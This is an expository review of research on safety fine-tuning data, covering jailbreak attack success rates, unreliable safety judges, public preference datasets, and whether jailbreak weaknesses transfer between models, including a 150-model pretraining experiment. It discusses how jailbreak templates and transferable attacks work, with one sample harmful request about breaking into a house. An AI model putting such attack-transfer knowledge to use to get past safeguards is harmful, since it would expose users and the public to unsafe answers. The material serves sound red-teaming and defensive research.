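# Model-specific and universal weaknesses in safety fine-tuning data

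## Safety fine-tuning data and the failures it is meant to correct

Safety fine-tuning teaches a language model to refuse some requests and answer the rest. Developers use datasets of thousands, sometimes hundreds of thousands, of example requests, each paired with an answer that the model should imitate or learn to prefer. These datasets are expensive to make, so groups share them, and developers often train a model on data that another group built around the mistakes of a quite different model.

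### Where a model learns to refuse

A chat model goes through several rounds of training. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, the pretraining corpus. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any text but has not been trained as an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer then trains the model to reproduce example answers to prompts. Preference training follows, using pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked as better, to shift the model towards the better one. Some developers add a final round of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable solutions, such as mathematics.

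Models mostly learn to refuse during SFT and preference training. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) published a complete training recipe, including the data. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 base models on 939,344 prompts. About 12% of those, 110,983, were harmful requests, harmless look-alikes and other requests that a model should not simply go along with. When they left these prompts out, their 8-billion-parameter (8B) model's average score on six safety tests fell from 93.1 to 74.7, while every other score changed by less than two points.

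Even without its safety data, Tülu 3 scored 74.7, while two other groups' fine-tuning mixtures, also on Llama 3 models of that size, scored only 43.5 and 47.8 on the same tests. So a good part of Tülu 3's caution probably came from general chat and instruction data that nobody had labelled as safety data, much of it written by GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

### Counting failures

A refusal is a response in which the model declines the user's request. A jailbreak prompt is a harmful request worded to get an answer from a model that would refuse the plain request, for instance by wrapping it in a role-play or a claimed research purpose. Researchers measure a model's resistance by testing it on a fixed set of harmful prompts and reporting the attack success rate (ASR), the share of prompts that draw an unsafe answer.

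A low ASR is easy to get, since a model that refuses everything scores zero. But refusing harmless requests because they look harmful is also an error, called over-refusal. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on general instructions plus a safety dataset of harmful prompts and harmless look-alikes. With the full dataset, disguised harmful prompts succeeded 1.7% of the time, and the model refused 1.6% of the disguised harmless ones. When the safety dataset contained only the harmful prompts, the ASR fell to 0.2%, but the model refused 54.4% of the disguised harmless prompts.

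Each experiment produces thousands of answers, so a second language model, called a judge, usually decides which are unsafe. It reads the prompt and the answer and returns a label or a score. Researchers set different thresholds for a successful attack, so the success rates from the following two studies are not comparable. In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o score answers from 1 to 5 and counted only the 5s as successful attacks. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) used human raters on a five-point scale and counted every score of 3 or higher, which includes partial answers full of disclaimers.

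Judges also make many mistakes. *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* (Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues, 2025) checked Llama-Guard-3-8B, a widely used judge from Meta, on 1,000 answers from ten models, with three human raters per answer. Excluding answers that raters marked as uncertain, the judge agreed with them 77.67% of the time. The raters agreed with one another only 75.48% of the time, so some apparent judge errors reflect real disagreement about what counts as harm. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) reports nearly the same figure for Llama-Guard, 102 matches out of 132, on a sample that deliberately over-represented disputed cases.

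The errors don't reliably cancel out. In *SARSteer* (2025), a study of models that take spoken input, human raters found 186 of 500 answers unsafe (an ASR of 37%), while the judge flagged 226 (45%). In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), the judge undercounted, missing 26 harmful answers in a sample of 270 and wrongly flagging 10 others. Using more judges doesn't help much either. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) ran seven on the same answers and measured their agreement at about 0.23, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is unanimity.

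*A Coin Flip for Safety* tested four judges, including Llama-Guard-3, against human labels on a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers. The judges did little better than guessing. These were hard cases, since another judge had already flagged every answer as harmful. But accuracy also depended on which model had written the answers. On replies to plain harmful requests, one judge was right 45% of the time when Llama-3.1-8B had written them and 58% of the time when the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma had. Part of an apparent difference in safety between two models can therefore come from the judge being more accurate on one model's answers than the other's. A gap of three or four points in ASR is weak evidence that one model is safer than another, though a gap of thirty is harder to attribute to the judge alone.

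### The four parts of a safety record

Suppose a preference dataset contains a record with the prompt "My neighbour is away this week. How do I open her back door without leaving a mark?" The chosen answer is "I can't help with getting into someone else's house. If she asked you to look in, ring her and find out where the key is." The rejected answer begins "Sure, that's easier than most people think" and goes on to explain how. The file usually doesn't include the rule used to select the record. Here, a developer tried many prompts on a model and kept those that produced replies a judge marked as unsafe, and the rejected answer was one of those replies.

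Every part of that record depends on a model, and none of them has to be the model that will train on it.

- **The prompt.** A language model may have written it, with that model's idea of what a harmful request sounds like. If a person wrote it, the person was often probing a particular model and adjusting to its replies.
- **The chosen answer.** Some models refuse in one curt sentence; others explain themselves and suggest an alternative. The trained model learns the manner along with the decision.
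- **The rejected answer.** This is a specimen of how one model fails. Another model might never have produced it, or might fail on the same prompt in some other way.
- **The selection rule.** "Keep what model A got wrong" gives a map of model A's weak points. Model B may already refuse half of those prompts, and may have weak points of its own that the map leaves out.

The source model is the one whose failures or answers went into the dataset, and the target model is the one that trains on it. The same model can be both. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues built a separate dataset for each target model from prompts it had failed on and its own unsafe answers, but they took the chosen answers from two other models.

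SFT uses only the prompt and the chosen answer. Preference training also needs the rejected answer, and a popular method for it is direct preference optimization (DPO). The developer keeps a frozen copy of the starting model. For each pair, DPO adjusts the model so that the chosen answer becomes more probable relative to the rejected one than it was in the frozen copy. Pairs that the model already separates widely have little further effect. Older methods first train an extra model to score answers, then have the model under training write new answers and learn from the scores. DPO works directly from a file of pairs instead. This also makes the pairs easy to reuse, because the procedure runs the same way whoever wrote the answers.

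### Who wrote the public datasets

In the best-known public safety datasets, the answers nearly always come from some model other than the one a later user wants to train.

| Dataset | Source of the prompts | Source of the answers | What decided between answers, or what went in |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, harmlessness part (2022) | Crowdworkers trying to provoke Anthropic's models | Anthropic's 52B models | Crowdworkers picked the more harmful of two answers |
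| BeaverTails (2023) | Anthropic's earlier red-team data | Alpaca-7B | Crowdworkers labelled and ranked the answers |
| PKU-SafeRLHF (2024) | Mostly Alpaca3-70B, some from WizardLM-30B-Uncensored | Three Alpaca models of 7B to 8B | Human and AI annotators together |
| WildJailbreak (2024) | GPT-4, with Mixtral and GPT-4 writing the disguised versions | GPT-3.5 | Filters removed weak and off-topic attacks |
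| Tülu 3 safety mixture, SFT (2024) | CoCoNot, WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix | GPT-4o wherever a weaker model had written the original | Developers removed prompts that overlapped with their tests |

HH-RLHF is the oldest of these datasets and comes closest to recording the failures of a single model. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how crowdworkers chatted with Anthropic's models and tried to draw out something harmful. At each turn the worker saw two replies and marked the worse one. Of roughly 44,000 such comparisons, 42,000 involved one 52-billion-parameter model, whose only training as an assistant had taught it to respond as if its prompt began with a set of example dialogues. The worse reply stayed in the conversation, which typically ran to about four comparisons, so the prompts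 in later turns also contain the 52B model's own bad answers.

The "chosen" answer in a preference dataset is the better of two, and both may be poor. *WildTeaming at Scale* reports that Llama 2 7B, fine-tuned on a general mixture stripped of refusals, had an attack success rate (ASR) of 59.1% on plain harmful requests. Adding public safety data (HH-RLHF, a sibling of PKU-SafeRLHF, and a collection of jailbreak prompts), with the preferred answers as text to imitate, gave a slightly worse ASR of 66.0%. Adding WildJailbreak instead lowered it to 3.1%. The public data did reduce the ASR for one family of well-known jailbreaks from 66.0% to 27.3%, though that family was also in the training mixture. The researchers suspected that the public data did poorly on plain requests because its labels are relative. That seems likely, but the comparison changes too many things at once to confirm it.

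The Peking University datasets mix their sources more. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) took opening questions that people had written to provoke other models and put them to Alpaca-7B, a version of Meta's first Llama with light instruction training. Annotators labelled 57% of the answers in the first release as unsafe. For its successor, *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024), a 70B Alpaca wrote 63.6% of the prompts and three much smaller Alpacas wrote the answers. (Wang and colleagues count the 70B model among the ones that answered, but the dataset's own paper lists it only as a source of prompts.) *PKU-SafeRLHF* used small models for the answers because other researchers could afford to train models of that size.

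The disguises for harmful requests in WildJailbreak depend partly on the failures of one model, Tulu2-7B, which had only light safety training. They were extracted from prompts in real chat logs that got an unsafe answer out of Tulu2-7B, then applied to plain requests that GPT-4 had written from a list of risk categories. A disguise that never worked on Tulu2-7B was therefore less likely to be included.

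Safety datasets also reuse prompts from one another. WildGuardMix supplies 50,000 of the prompts in Tülu 3's safety mixture. *WildGuard* (2024) reports that the dataset combines synthetic prompts with others from HH-RLHF and Anthropic's red-team data. A question that a crowdworker wrote to red-team a 52B Anthropic model can reappear two years later in the data used to fine-tune Llama 3.1, with a new answer from GPT-4o.

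Tülu 3's preference data is mixed in another way. Lambert and colleagues sampled answers from a pool of models and had GPT-4o rate them for helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness, with no separate rating for harm. Of the pairs they first built on prompts from the SFT stage, 19,444 included an answer from the model in training (on-policy data) and 96,911 came entirely from other models (off-policy data). After this round of preference tuning, the 8B model's average safety score fell from 93.1 to 87.2. The rating scheme may have contributed to the drop, but no experiment isolated its effect.

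All of this is still in use. *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (2026) trains Qwen3-8B-Base, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on HH-RLHF, and *Suan* (2026) uses both HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF to study DPO for safety. Newer recipes deliberately use data even further from the target model's own output. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes 125,000 of the general preference pairs used to train Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, in which a large Qwen model wrote every chosen answer and a tiny one wrote every rejected answer.

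A record of one model's failures is a fair guide to another's if models mostly fail on the same prompts for the same reasons. But if each model has its own weak points, much of a borrowed dataset addresses problems the target model doesn't have. The datasets alone don't show which is the case. This raises the questions of when safety data made around one model works for another, and whether weaknesses in refusing come from the pretraining corpus, chance variation in a particular pretraining run, the architecture or the tuning.

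## What makes a weakness shared or specific to one model

The success rate of harmful prompts doesn't show whether two models share the same weaknesses. Suppose models A and B each answer 30 of 100 harmful prompts and refuse the rest. If both answer prompts 1 to 30, a dataset made of A's failures covers all of B's. But if A answers prompts 1 to 30 and B answers prompts 31 to 60, the same dataset contains none of B's failures.

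### How often a model fails and where

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, measure a model's mean vulnerability separately from its vulnerability profile. They give the model each prompt 20 times and discard garbled answers. The model's vulnerability on that prompt is the share of the remaining answers that are not refusals. Its mean vulnerability is the average over all prompts, which is 30% for both invented models. Its vulnerability profile is the list of its rates on each prompt. Unlike the profile, the mean doesn't show which prompts the model failed to refuse.

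Vulnerability in this sense is broader than the attack success rate (ASR) because it also counts answers that are neither refusals nor unsafe. If a model responds to a disguised request with vague, harmless advice, its vulnerability increases without any change in its ASR.

The repeated tries matter because a model's answers are partly random. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, collected ten answers to each jailbreak prompt and had a judge score them from 0 (safe or irrelevant) to 1 (fully helpful with the harmful request). For nearly one in five prompts, the ten scores spanned the full range from 0 to 1. A profile built from a single answer to each of those prompts would largely reflect chance.

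### Comparing two profiles

Agreement between two profiles is usually measured by their Pearson correlation. It is 1 when the rates rise and fall together perfectly across prompts, and 0 when one model's rates don't help predict the other's. If the invented models fail on the same 30 prompts, their profiles correlate at 1. If they share 20 failures, the correlation is 0.52. If they share nine, the number expected by chance (30% of 30), it is 0. If they share none, it is −0.43.

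Adding the same amount to every rate in one model's profile doesn't change its correlation with another model's profile. One model can therefore fail far more often than another even when their profiles are perfectly correlated. Two models with the same mean failure rate can also have unrelated profiles.

Sampling noise pulls the observed correlation down. If a model would answer a certain prompt half the time in the long run, a batch of 20 tries will typically give a rate somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6. So even one model tested twice won't produce two identical profiles. Chang and colleagues remove this noise with a correction that the psychologist Charles Spearman published in 1904:

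corrected correlation = observed correlation ÷ √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

A profile's reliability is its expected correlation with a second measurement of the same model. To estimate it, Chang and colleagues split each model's answers into odd-numbered and even-numbered halves, compute a profile from each half and correlate the two. Because a profile from half the answers is noisier than one from all of them, they use a standard formula, 2h ÷ (1 + h), to convert the correlation h between the halves into a reliability for the full set. For example, a correlation of 0.82 between the halves gives a reliability of 0.90. If two models both have a reliability of 0.90 and their observed correlation is 0.75, the corrected correlation is 0.75 ÷ 0.90, or 0.83.

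The correction accounts only for sampling noise. If a judge misreads the same style of refusal in both models, the error appears in both profiles and makes them look more alike than they are. If a model answers nearly everything, its rates cluster near 1, which leaves little variation to compare, and correcting for sampling noise does not restore it.

### Strong disguises, hard requests and particular pairings

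Two models' profiles can correlate highly for reasons that have little to do with how the models were trained. A typical jailbreak prompt combines a harmful request with a template, a reusable disguise such as a role-play. Some templates work on almost every model, and some requests are hard for any model to refuse, perhaps because they look innocent. Both raise the correlation between any two models. The remaining variation comes from particular pairings, in which a request gets through in a certain template although neither is especially effective in general.

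To separate the three, a researcher needs to test the same requests in several templates and the same templates with several requests. Chang and colleagues did this with 1,212 human-written jailbreak prompts from *HarmBench*, a public test that Mazeika, Phan and colleagues released in 2024. Each prompt puts one of 300 requests in one of 91 templates. For every model, Chang and colleagues fitted one number for the strength of each template and one for the difficulty of each request, then subtracted both from the observed rates.

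Suppose a model answers 40% of such prompts on average. A strong template adds 30 points and a request the model readily refuses subtracts 20, so the expected rate for that combination is 50%. If the model answers 90% of the time, the extra 40 points come from the specific pairing of template and request. When a second model has a similar surplus on the same prompt, the two models share a weakness to that pairing, beyond a general weakness to strong templates.

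Examples of a template that defeats every model are useful to every developer. A dataset made up mostly of pairings that happened to defeat its source model may not help developers of other models. Real test sets contain both kinds of example. Chang and colleagues tested twelve small models pretrained on the same corpus. Out of 3,212 prompts, they counted 151 that every model answered at least 90% of the time and 215 that no model answered more than 10% of the time.

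Exam designers face a similar problem, since a pupil can fail a question because the pupil is weak or because the question is hard. Their method, item response theory, has recently spread to safety testing. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) gives each model a single number for its overall safety, θ, and gives each prompt a difficulty b and a discrimination a. The probability of a safe response is then

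P(safe) = σ(a × (θ − b))

where σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. For a model with θ = 1 and prompts with a = 1, the formula gives a safe response 73% of the time on an easy prompt (b = 0) and 27% of the time on a hard one (b = 2). A larger a means that the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones more sharply.

Under this formula, two models with the same θ have the same expected result on every prompt, so every weakness it describes is shared. A weakness specific to one model would appear as a misfit, a prompt on which the model does much worse than its θ predicts.

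*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) uses a method called differential item functioning to look for HarmBench prompts on which equally able models perform differently depending on their developer. The method sorts models into bands of roughly equal refusal ability and compares developers within each band. If one developer's models pass a prompt more often than equally able models from other developers, passing that prompt depends on something besides general refusal ability.

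Some evidence suggests that released models differ along only a few broad dimensions. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) fitted item response models to 192 language models and 5,255 test items from eight safety benchmarks. Three underlying factors, which it labels refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77% of the variance between the language models' abilities. But each ability summarizes many items, so the models could still differ widely on individual prompts, which are what matter when deciding whether to train on another model's failures.

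### A swap test for datasets

Profiles describe models before any further training. Whether data built around one model helps another is a question about what happens afterwards, and answering it takes an experiment. The developer builds one dataset from A's failures and another of the same size from B's, then trains a fresh copy of each model on each dataset. Here is how the four results might look, with invented numbers:

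| | Model A (ASR 40% before) | Model B (ASR 30% before) |
|---|---|---|
| After training on A's failures | 15% | 20% |
| After training on B's failures | 25% | 10% |

Fine-tuning each model on data from its own failures lowers A's attack success rate by 25 points and B's by 20, an average of 22.5. Fine-tuning each on data from the other model's failures lowers A's rate by 15 points and B's by 10, an average of 12.5. So 12.5 points of the improvement are shared, since they occur whichever model supplied the failures, and the remaining 10 are specific to data from the model being trained. The larger the specific part is relative to the shared part, the more model-specific the data.

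This estimate requires all four runs. A developer who had tried only the data from A's failures would see a gain of 25 points for A and 10 for B, and might call the whole 15-point difference specific. But A improves by 5 points more than B on average across the two datasets, partly because it started with more failures to correct, and those 5 points don't depend on whose failures went into the data. Averaging over both directions cancels them. It would also cancel any advantage that one dataset had for every model, such as more varied prompts. This assumes that the effects add up, which fails when the ASR is near zero, since a model with an ASR of 4% can't improve by 10 points on any data.

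The shared part includes whatever improvement any decent safety dataset would have produced. The developer can measure this by adding to the comparison a third dataset of the same size, with prompts picked at random. If random prompts also lower the ASR by 12.5 points, then selecting prompts because another model failed on them made no difference.

The developer has to draw the test prompts from outside both datasets, because a test made of model A's failures would favour the data from A. The test also has to include harmless prompts to catch over-refusal. Current judges are so unreliable that a model-specific effect of two or three points means very little unless it recurs when the training runs are repeated.

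A safety record has several parts, and swapping whole records shows only that something in them is specific to the source model. Swapping one part at a time is more informative. For instance, the developer could have a third model write the refusals for both the prompts A failed on and the prompts B failed on, so that only the choice of prompts differs. The developer could also keep the prompts fixed and swap only the rejected answers.

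A low correlation between two profiles doesn't guarantee a large specific part in the swap test, because fine-tuning on 30 prompts changes a model's behaviour on many others, and B may learn something general from examples it would have refused anyway. Experiments are needed to measure how far such learning spreads.

### How far released models agree

Early comparisons gave mixed evidence on whether models in the same family share weaknesses. Mazeika and colleagues (2024) ran 18 attack methods against 33 models and defences and found that success rates were similar within a model family but varied widely between families. No method broke every model, and every model was vulnerable to at least one method. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) found in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* that text strings optimized by automatic search against one model transferred inconsistently among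 13 open models, even between two sizes of Llama 2.

These findings are compatible because two models in the same family can have similar average failure rates but fail on different prompts. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues also found that weak spots differed within families.

Angell and colleagues tried more systematically to predict which models fail together. They tested 20 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, ranging from half a billion to 70 billion parameters. They gave each model 10,329 prompts, made by applying 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests. They then formed all 380 ordered pairs of source and target models.

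For each pair of models, they tested whether a prompt's average score on the source model predicted success on the target. A prompt counted as a success if the best of the target's ten answers scored above 0.5. They measured transfer by how often a prompt that succeeded on the target had a higher average source score than one that failed. This would happen half the time if source scores didn't predict success.

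Angell and colleagues compared this with how similarly the two models represent text internally. When a model reads a prompt, each of its layers turns the text into a long list of numbers, which can be pictured as a point in space. Prompts that the model treats as alike have points close together. The researchers gave 10,000 harmless instructions to every model and recorded the points from a layer about 80% of the way through. They used harmless text so that the comparison would not depend on the models' refusals.

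Each model has its own space, often with a different number of dimensions, so coordinates can't be compared between models. The researchers instead listed, for every instruction, the 100 others nearest to it in each model. The similarity of two models is the number of neighbour links that appear in both, divided by the number that appear in at least one. For example, two lists of 100 with 50 entries in common have 150 distinct entries, so their overlap is 0.33. Two lists drawn at random would share about one entry. The similarity between models rarely went above 0.5, which corresponds to about 67 common neighbours in 100.

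No pair of models with highly similar representations showed weak transfer, but some pairs with low similarity showed strong transfer. Similar representations therefore seemed sufficient but not necessary for shared failures. The relationship was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

The 33 strategies differ a good deal in strength, which helps explain the strong transfer between dissimilar models. The transfer measure rises whenever the source model's scores separate strong strategies from weak ones, so any two models vulnerable to the same few powerful templates will do well on it. The study doesn't subtract the effects of template strength or request difficulty, so it can't show whether similar models are also vulnerable to the same specific combinations of template and request.

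A common origin might explain both the similar representations and the shared failures of models in one family, since these models often share pretraining data and small ones are sometimes trained using a larger one. However, when Angell and colleagues experimentally increased the similarity of three pairs of models from different families, transfer also increased.

### Gaps that recur across developers

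Some weaknesses appear in models from several developers. In *Safety Is Not Universal*, Brito, Rios and colleagues (2026) tested whether models are equally unwilling to produce hate speech about different groups of people. They generated 43,961 disguised requests in English and Portuguese, aimed at 16 minority groups. They used the same four kinds of disguise for every group, with about 2,000 prompts per group in each language that covered it. They gave the prompts to twelve open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, as well as Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o mini. Three judge models voted on whether each answer was safe.

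Within a single model, the rate of safe answers varied by up to 42% depending on which group the prompt was about. The models also tended to protect the same groups. In English, the rate was highest on prompts about Black people, on average 12 points above the models' overall level, and lowest on prompts about disability, 8 points below it. The same groups ranked highest and lowest in Portuguese, but the gaps were smaller, at about 5 and 4 points.

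A model that rarely refuses can appear to treat groups equally. The 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen gave safe answers only 2% of the time, with almost no difference between groups. The 32-billion-parameter version gave safe answers 16% of the time overall, but the rate was 31% for prompts about Black people, 7% for prompts about mental disability and 8% for prompts about physical disability. Brito and colleagues conclude that the extra caution in larger models is uneven across groups. Part of the pattern is arithmetic, though, because rates that are all close to zero can differ only slightly.

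They suspect that safety training reflects American public debate, which covers some groups thoroughly and others hardly at all. If so, the models share a gap in coverage, and a dataset that filled it for one model would probably help the others. This is plausible, but they inferred it from the models' answers and did not trace it to any training data. The prompts could also explain the weakness. Each group's prompts started from a different set of hateful texts, so those about disability may have been harder for any model to recognise as hateful.

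*Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* describes a regional gap of the same sort. GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus had a joint failure rate of 41.7% on its tests, and they had particular trouble with local harms such as "Yahoo-Yahoo", a Nigerian name for online fraud. Here again, the three developers may have left the same material out of their safety fine-tuning data, or the requests may have been hard to recognise as harmful without local knowledge.

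Filling a gap in coverage may not require examples of every missing case. Brito and colleagues used DPO to train a Llama model with about one billion parameters, with the model's own unsafe answers as the rejected answers and refusals from Gemini as the chosen ones. The training data left out every prompt about Native Americans, but the model's rate of safe answers on those prompts still rose from 32% to 73%. In a second experiment, they held out the kind of prompt disguise that the model handled worst, and its rate of safe answers on those prompts rose from 6% to 39%.

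So a model can improve a great deal on prompts that its training data didn't cover. This is why two models with different weaknesses might still benefit from each other's data. It also suggests that a small model could learn the missing groups.

However, the size of the improvement is uncertain because the researchers did not test harmless prompts. Some or all of the gain could have come from the model refusing anything that mentions a minority or resembles a disguise, rather than from a better grasp of what is harmful. The smaller gain on the unseen disguise is consistent with learning spreading more easily to a new target than to a new form of attack, but it may have other causes, since the researchers tested only one model, with one held-out target and one held-out form of attack.

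### Why agreement doesn't reveal its cause

When two released models fail on the same prompts, there are usually several possible explanations. Their pretraining corpora overlap, because both contain much of the public web. Their developers may have used the same public safety datasets, or different datasets with the same omissions. The models may have nearly identical architectures. One may have trained on the other's answers, as Tülu 3 did on GPT-4o's, or both may have trained on a third model's answers. The prompts may also be hard for any model to refuse, in which case the shared failures are not evidence about the models' histories.

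The same difficulty arises in research on other kinds of error. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors correlated at between 0.74 and 0.82, although three separate companies had built them. The study lists overlapping training data, similar tuning from human feedback and similar architecture as possible reasons, and the correlations fit all three equally well.

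Models from different providers or families don't necessarily fail independently. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models with the same architecture or provider were more likely to make the same mistakes, but that larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their architectures and providers differed. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) concludes that auditors should use models' behaviour to estimate how closely they are related, since counting providers or families may overstate their diversity. Such estimates help predict whether two models will fail together, but they don't identify what in their training made them alike.

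Comparing models within a family rules out few explanations for a shared weakness. Mazeika and colleagues found that attacks succeeded at similar rates on small and large models in the same family, and inferred that training data and procedures matter far more than size. Their results are evidence against size as the main factor. But models in a family usually share a corpus, an architecture and a tuning method, so the comparison can't show which of these made them similarly vulnerable.

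Disagreement between models is just as ambiguous. If Llama and Qwen models of equal size fail on different prompts, the cause could be their corpora, their tuning, or chance. Pretraining starts from random weights and processes the text in random order, so a second run on the same corpus produces a different model. Developers normally release one run, so outsiders can't see how much another would have differed. A weakness that seems to come from Meta's data might not have appeared if Meta had trained the same model again.

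These explanations lead to different advice. If models fail together because their tuning data has the same gaps, one good dataset could fix many models. If each pretraining run creates its own weaknesses, a list of failures becomes partly outdated whenever a developer pretrains a new model, even on the same corpus. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers need models that differ in one respect at a time. Chang and colleagues trained 150 small models for this purpose.

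## Pretraining data, pretraining run and safety tuning compared in 150 models

Pretraining a model twice on the same text produces two models with nearly the same average scores on standard tests. Chang and colleagues asked whether two such models, after the same safety fine-tuning, would also fail on the same jailbreak prompts. Their failures overlapped a good deal but differed noticeably, and the difference barely grew when the models were also pretrained on different text.

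### Twenty-five corpora, three runs each

The study needed several complete pretraining runs on each corpus, and one run of a 1-billion-parameter (1B) model takes about 745 GPU hours. Chang and colleagues therefore started from existing models. *DataDecide* (2025) introduced a public suite of models for comparing pretraining corpora. The models range from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and each was trained on up to 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from one of 25 corpora. These corpora are public text collections and filtered versions or mixtures of them.

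For each corpus, the suite includes three fully trained 1B models that differ only in their random seed, the number that fixes a model's starting weights and the order of its training text. This gave the researchers 75 base models.

The researchers fine-tuned all 75 base models in the same way. They first ran SFT on the Tülu 3 mixture, in which 110,800 of 866,138 examples were safety data. They then ran DPO on 378,301 preference pairs that the Allen Institute for AI had built for a different model, its own OLMo 2. They tuned each base model twice, shuffling the examples differently each time, which produced 150 models.

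Each model then gave 20 answers to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts, about 9.6 million answers in all. The prompts were the 1,212 human-written ones from HarmBench and 2,000 from the test portion of WildJailbreak. The researchers had already dropped every prompt that overlapped heavily with the tuning data. They used a judge model, WildGuard, to identify which answers were refusals.

The 150 models form three kinds of pairs. Some pairs come from the same base model and differ only in the order of their tuning examples; Chang and colleagues call these twins. Others share a pretraining corpus but come from different pretraining runs, and the rest share neither. Comparing twins with pairs that share only a corpus shows how much agreement comes from sharing a run, and comparing those pairs with the rest shows how much comes from sharing a corpus.

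### Where the models fail

The table shows how closely each kind of pair agreed. The first column of figures gives the correlation between vulnerability profiles, corrected for sampling noise. The second gives the same correlation on the HarmBench prompts after subtracting the strength of each template and the difficulty of each request. The last column shows how often prompts that got a non-refusal at least nine times in ten from one model also did so with the other.

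| What the two models share | Profile correlation | Correlation of specific pairings | Reliable jailbreaks that carry over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model (twins) | 0.984 | 0.946 | 75.0% |
| Corpus only | 0.811 | 0.421 | 60.9% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 0.365 | 58.7% |

Changing the run lowered the profile correlation by 0.173. Changing the corpus as well lowered it by another 0.032, less than a fifth as much. Before the experiment, Chang and colleagues had recorded a prediction that the corpus would matter at least as much as the run. The ordering in the table held for all 25 corpora. The profiles of even the least similar twins correlated more strongly than those of any two models from different runs.

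Still, 0.811 is a high correlation. A straight-line prediction from one profile accounts for 66% of the variation in the other (0.811 squared), compared with 97% for twins and 61% for models from different corpora. Between two runs on one corpus, only about 0.2% of prompts reversed outright, working nearly always on one model and hardly ever on the other.

About 22% of the prompts were reliable jailbreaks for a typical model, so chance alone would produce a carry-over rate of about 22%. A reliable jailbreak for one run was also reliable for another 60.9% of the time, far more often than a random prompt would be.

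In a further test, closer to what a developer does when collecting failures, the researchers took the tenth of the prompts that worked best on one model and tried them on another. These prompts succeeded 93% as often on a model from a different run and 92% as often on a model from a different corpus. Most of the prompts that cause one model's worst failures therefore also get past the other models in this study.

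Much of that overlap comes from strong templates and hard requests. When both effects are subtracted, the correlation between two runs falls to 0.421, while the correlation between twins stays at 0.946. A weakness to a particular pairing of request and template is therefore much more likely to be specific to a single run.

One corpus was an exception. It contained only the 3% of documents in a large web corpus that a classifier for educational text ranked highest. Models trained on it correlated with those from other corpora at just 0.647, although two runs on it agreed about as well as two runs on any other corpus. For this corpus, changing the text reduced agreement nearly as much as changing the run, so heavy filtering can evidently affect where a model fails. The average effect of 0.032 may be small partly because the 25 corpora resemble one another. They come from five families of datasets,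 and three are blends of two others. Two companies' private corpora could differ by more.

### How often the models fail

The corpus seems to matter more for a model's average failure rate. Chang and colleagues found that the corpus accounted for 49% of the variance in this rate across the 150 models, the pretraining run for 32% and the order of the tuning examples for 19%. Differences between models that are uniform across prompts do not affect profile correlations.

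These shares are very uncertain because there were only 25 corpora to compare. The 95% interval is 12% to 70% for the corpus and 16% to 59% for the run. The shares also depend on the judge. When the researchers used another judge model, Qwen3Guard, the corpus accounted for 23%, the run for 49% and the tuning order for 28%. The results support the claim that the corpus affects how often a model fails, but the run could matter more.

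The pretraining run explained 72% of the variance in over-refusal, and the corpus explained 12%. Over-refusal was measured on harmless prompts, most of which look harmful. On the most closely studied corpus, models from one run answered 60% of these prompts on average and models from another answered 72%, although both runs used the same text and the same safety data. A developer who saw that gap between two products would probably look for its cause in the safety tuning.

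### Pretraining again from the same seed

If the random seed determines where a model fails, repeating a run with the same seed should reproduce the model's failure profile. Chang and colleagues tested this by pretraining one of the 1B models twice more with the original code, starting weights, data and data order. They fine-tuned each new base model four times and compared the results with the original.

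On this corpus, the profiles of models from different runs correlated at 0.844 when the runs shared a seed and at 0.814 when they did not. Twins correlated at 0.985, so sharing a seed raised the correlation by less than a fifth of the difference between different-seed runs and twins.

Repeats of the same run differ because a GPU adds many numbers in parallel, and the order of the additions can vary between executions, which changes the rounding. In a separate check, repeated runs already differed by a few parts in a million after the first training step. The differences grew over tens of thousands of steps, and by the end the first repeat's weights were 94% as far from the original run's weights as those of a run with a different seed.

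Two more pretraining runs separated the parts of the seed. One shared only the original's starting weights, and the other shared only its reading order. Both gave a correlation of 0.822, compared with 0.823 when neither was shared. So a developer cannot reproduce the same weaknesses by recording the seed. As far as these experiments show, only models built on the same run's final weights closely share a weakness profile.

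### What one model can show about an attack or a corpus

Most published jailbreak tests use one model from one run. To see how far such results generalize, Chang and colleagues ranked the 91 HarmBench templates by their success against each model. The best template for one model was also the best for its twin in 67% of cases, but for a model from another run on the same corpus in only 27%.

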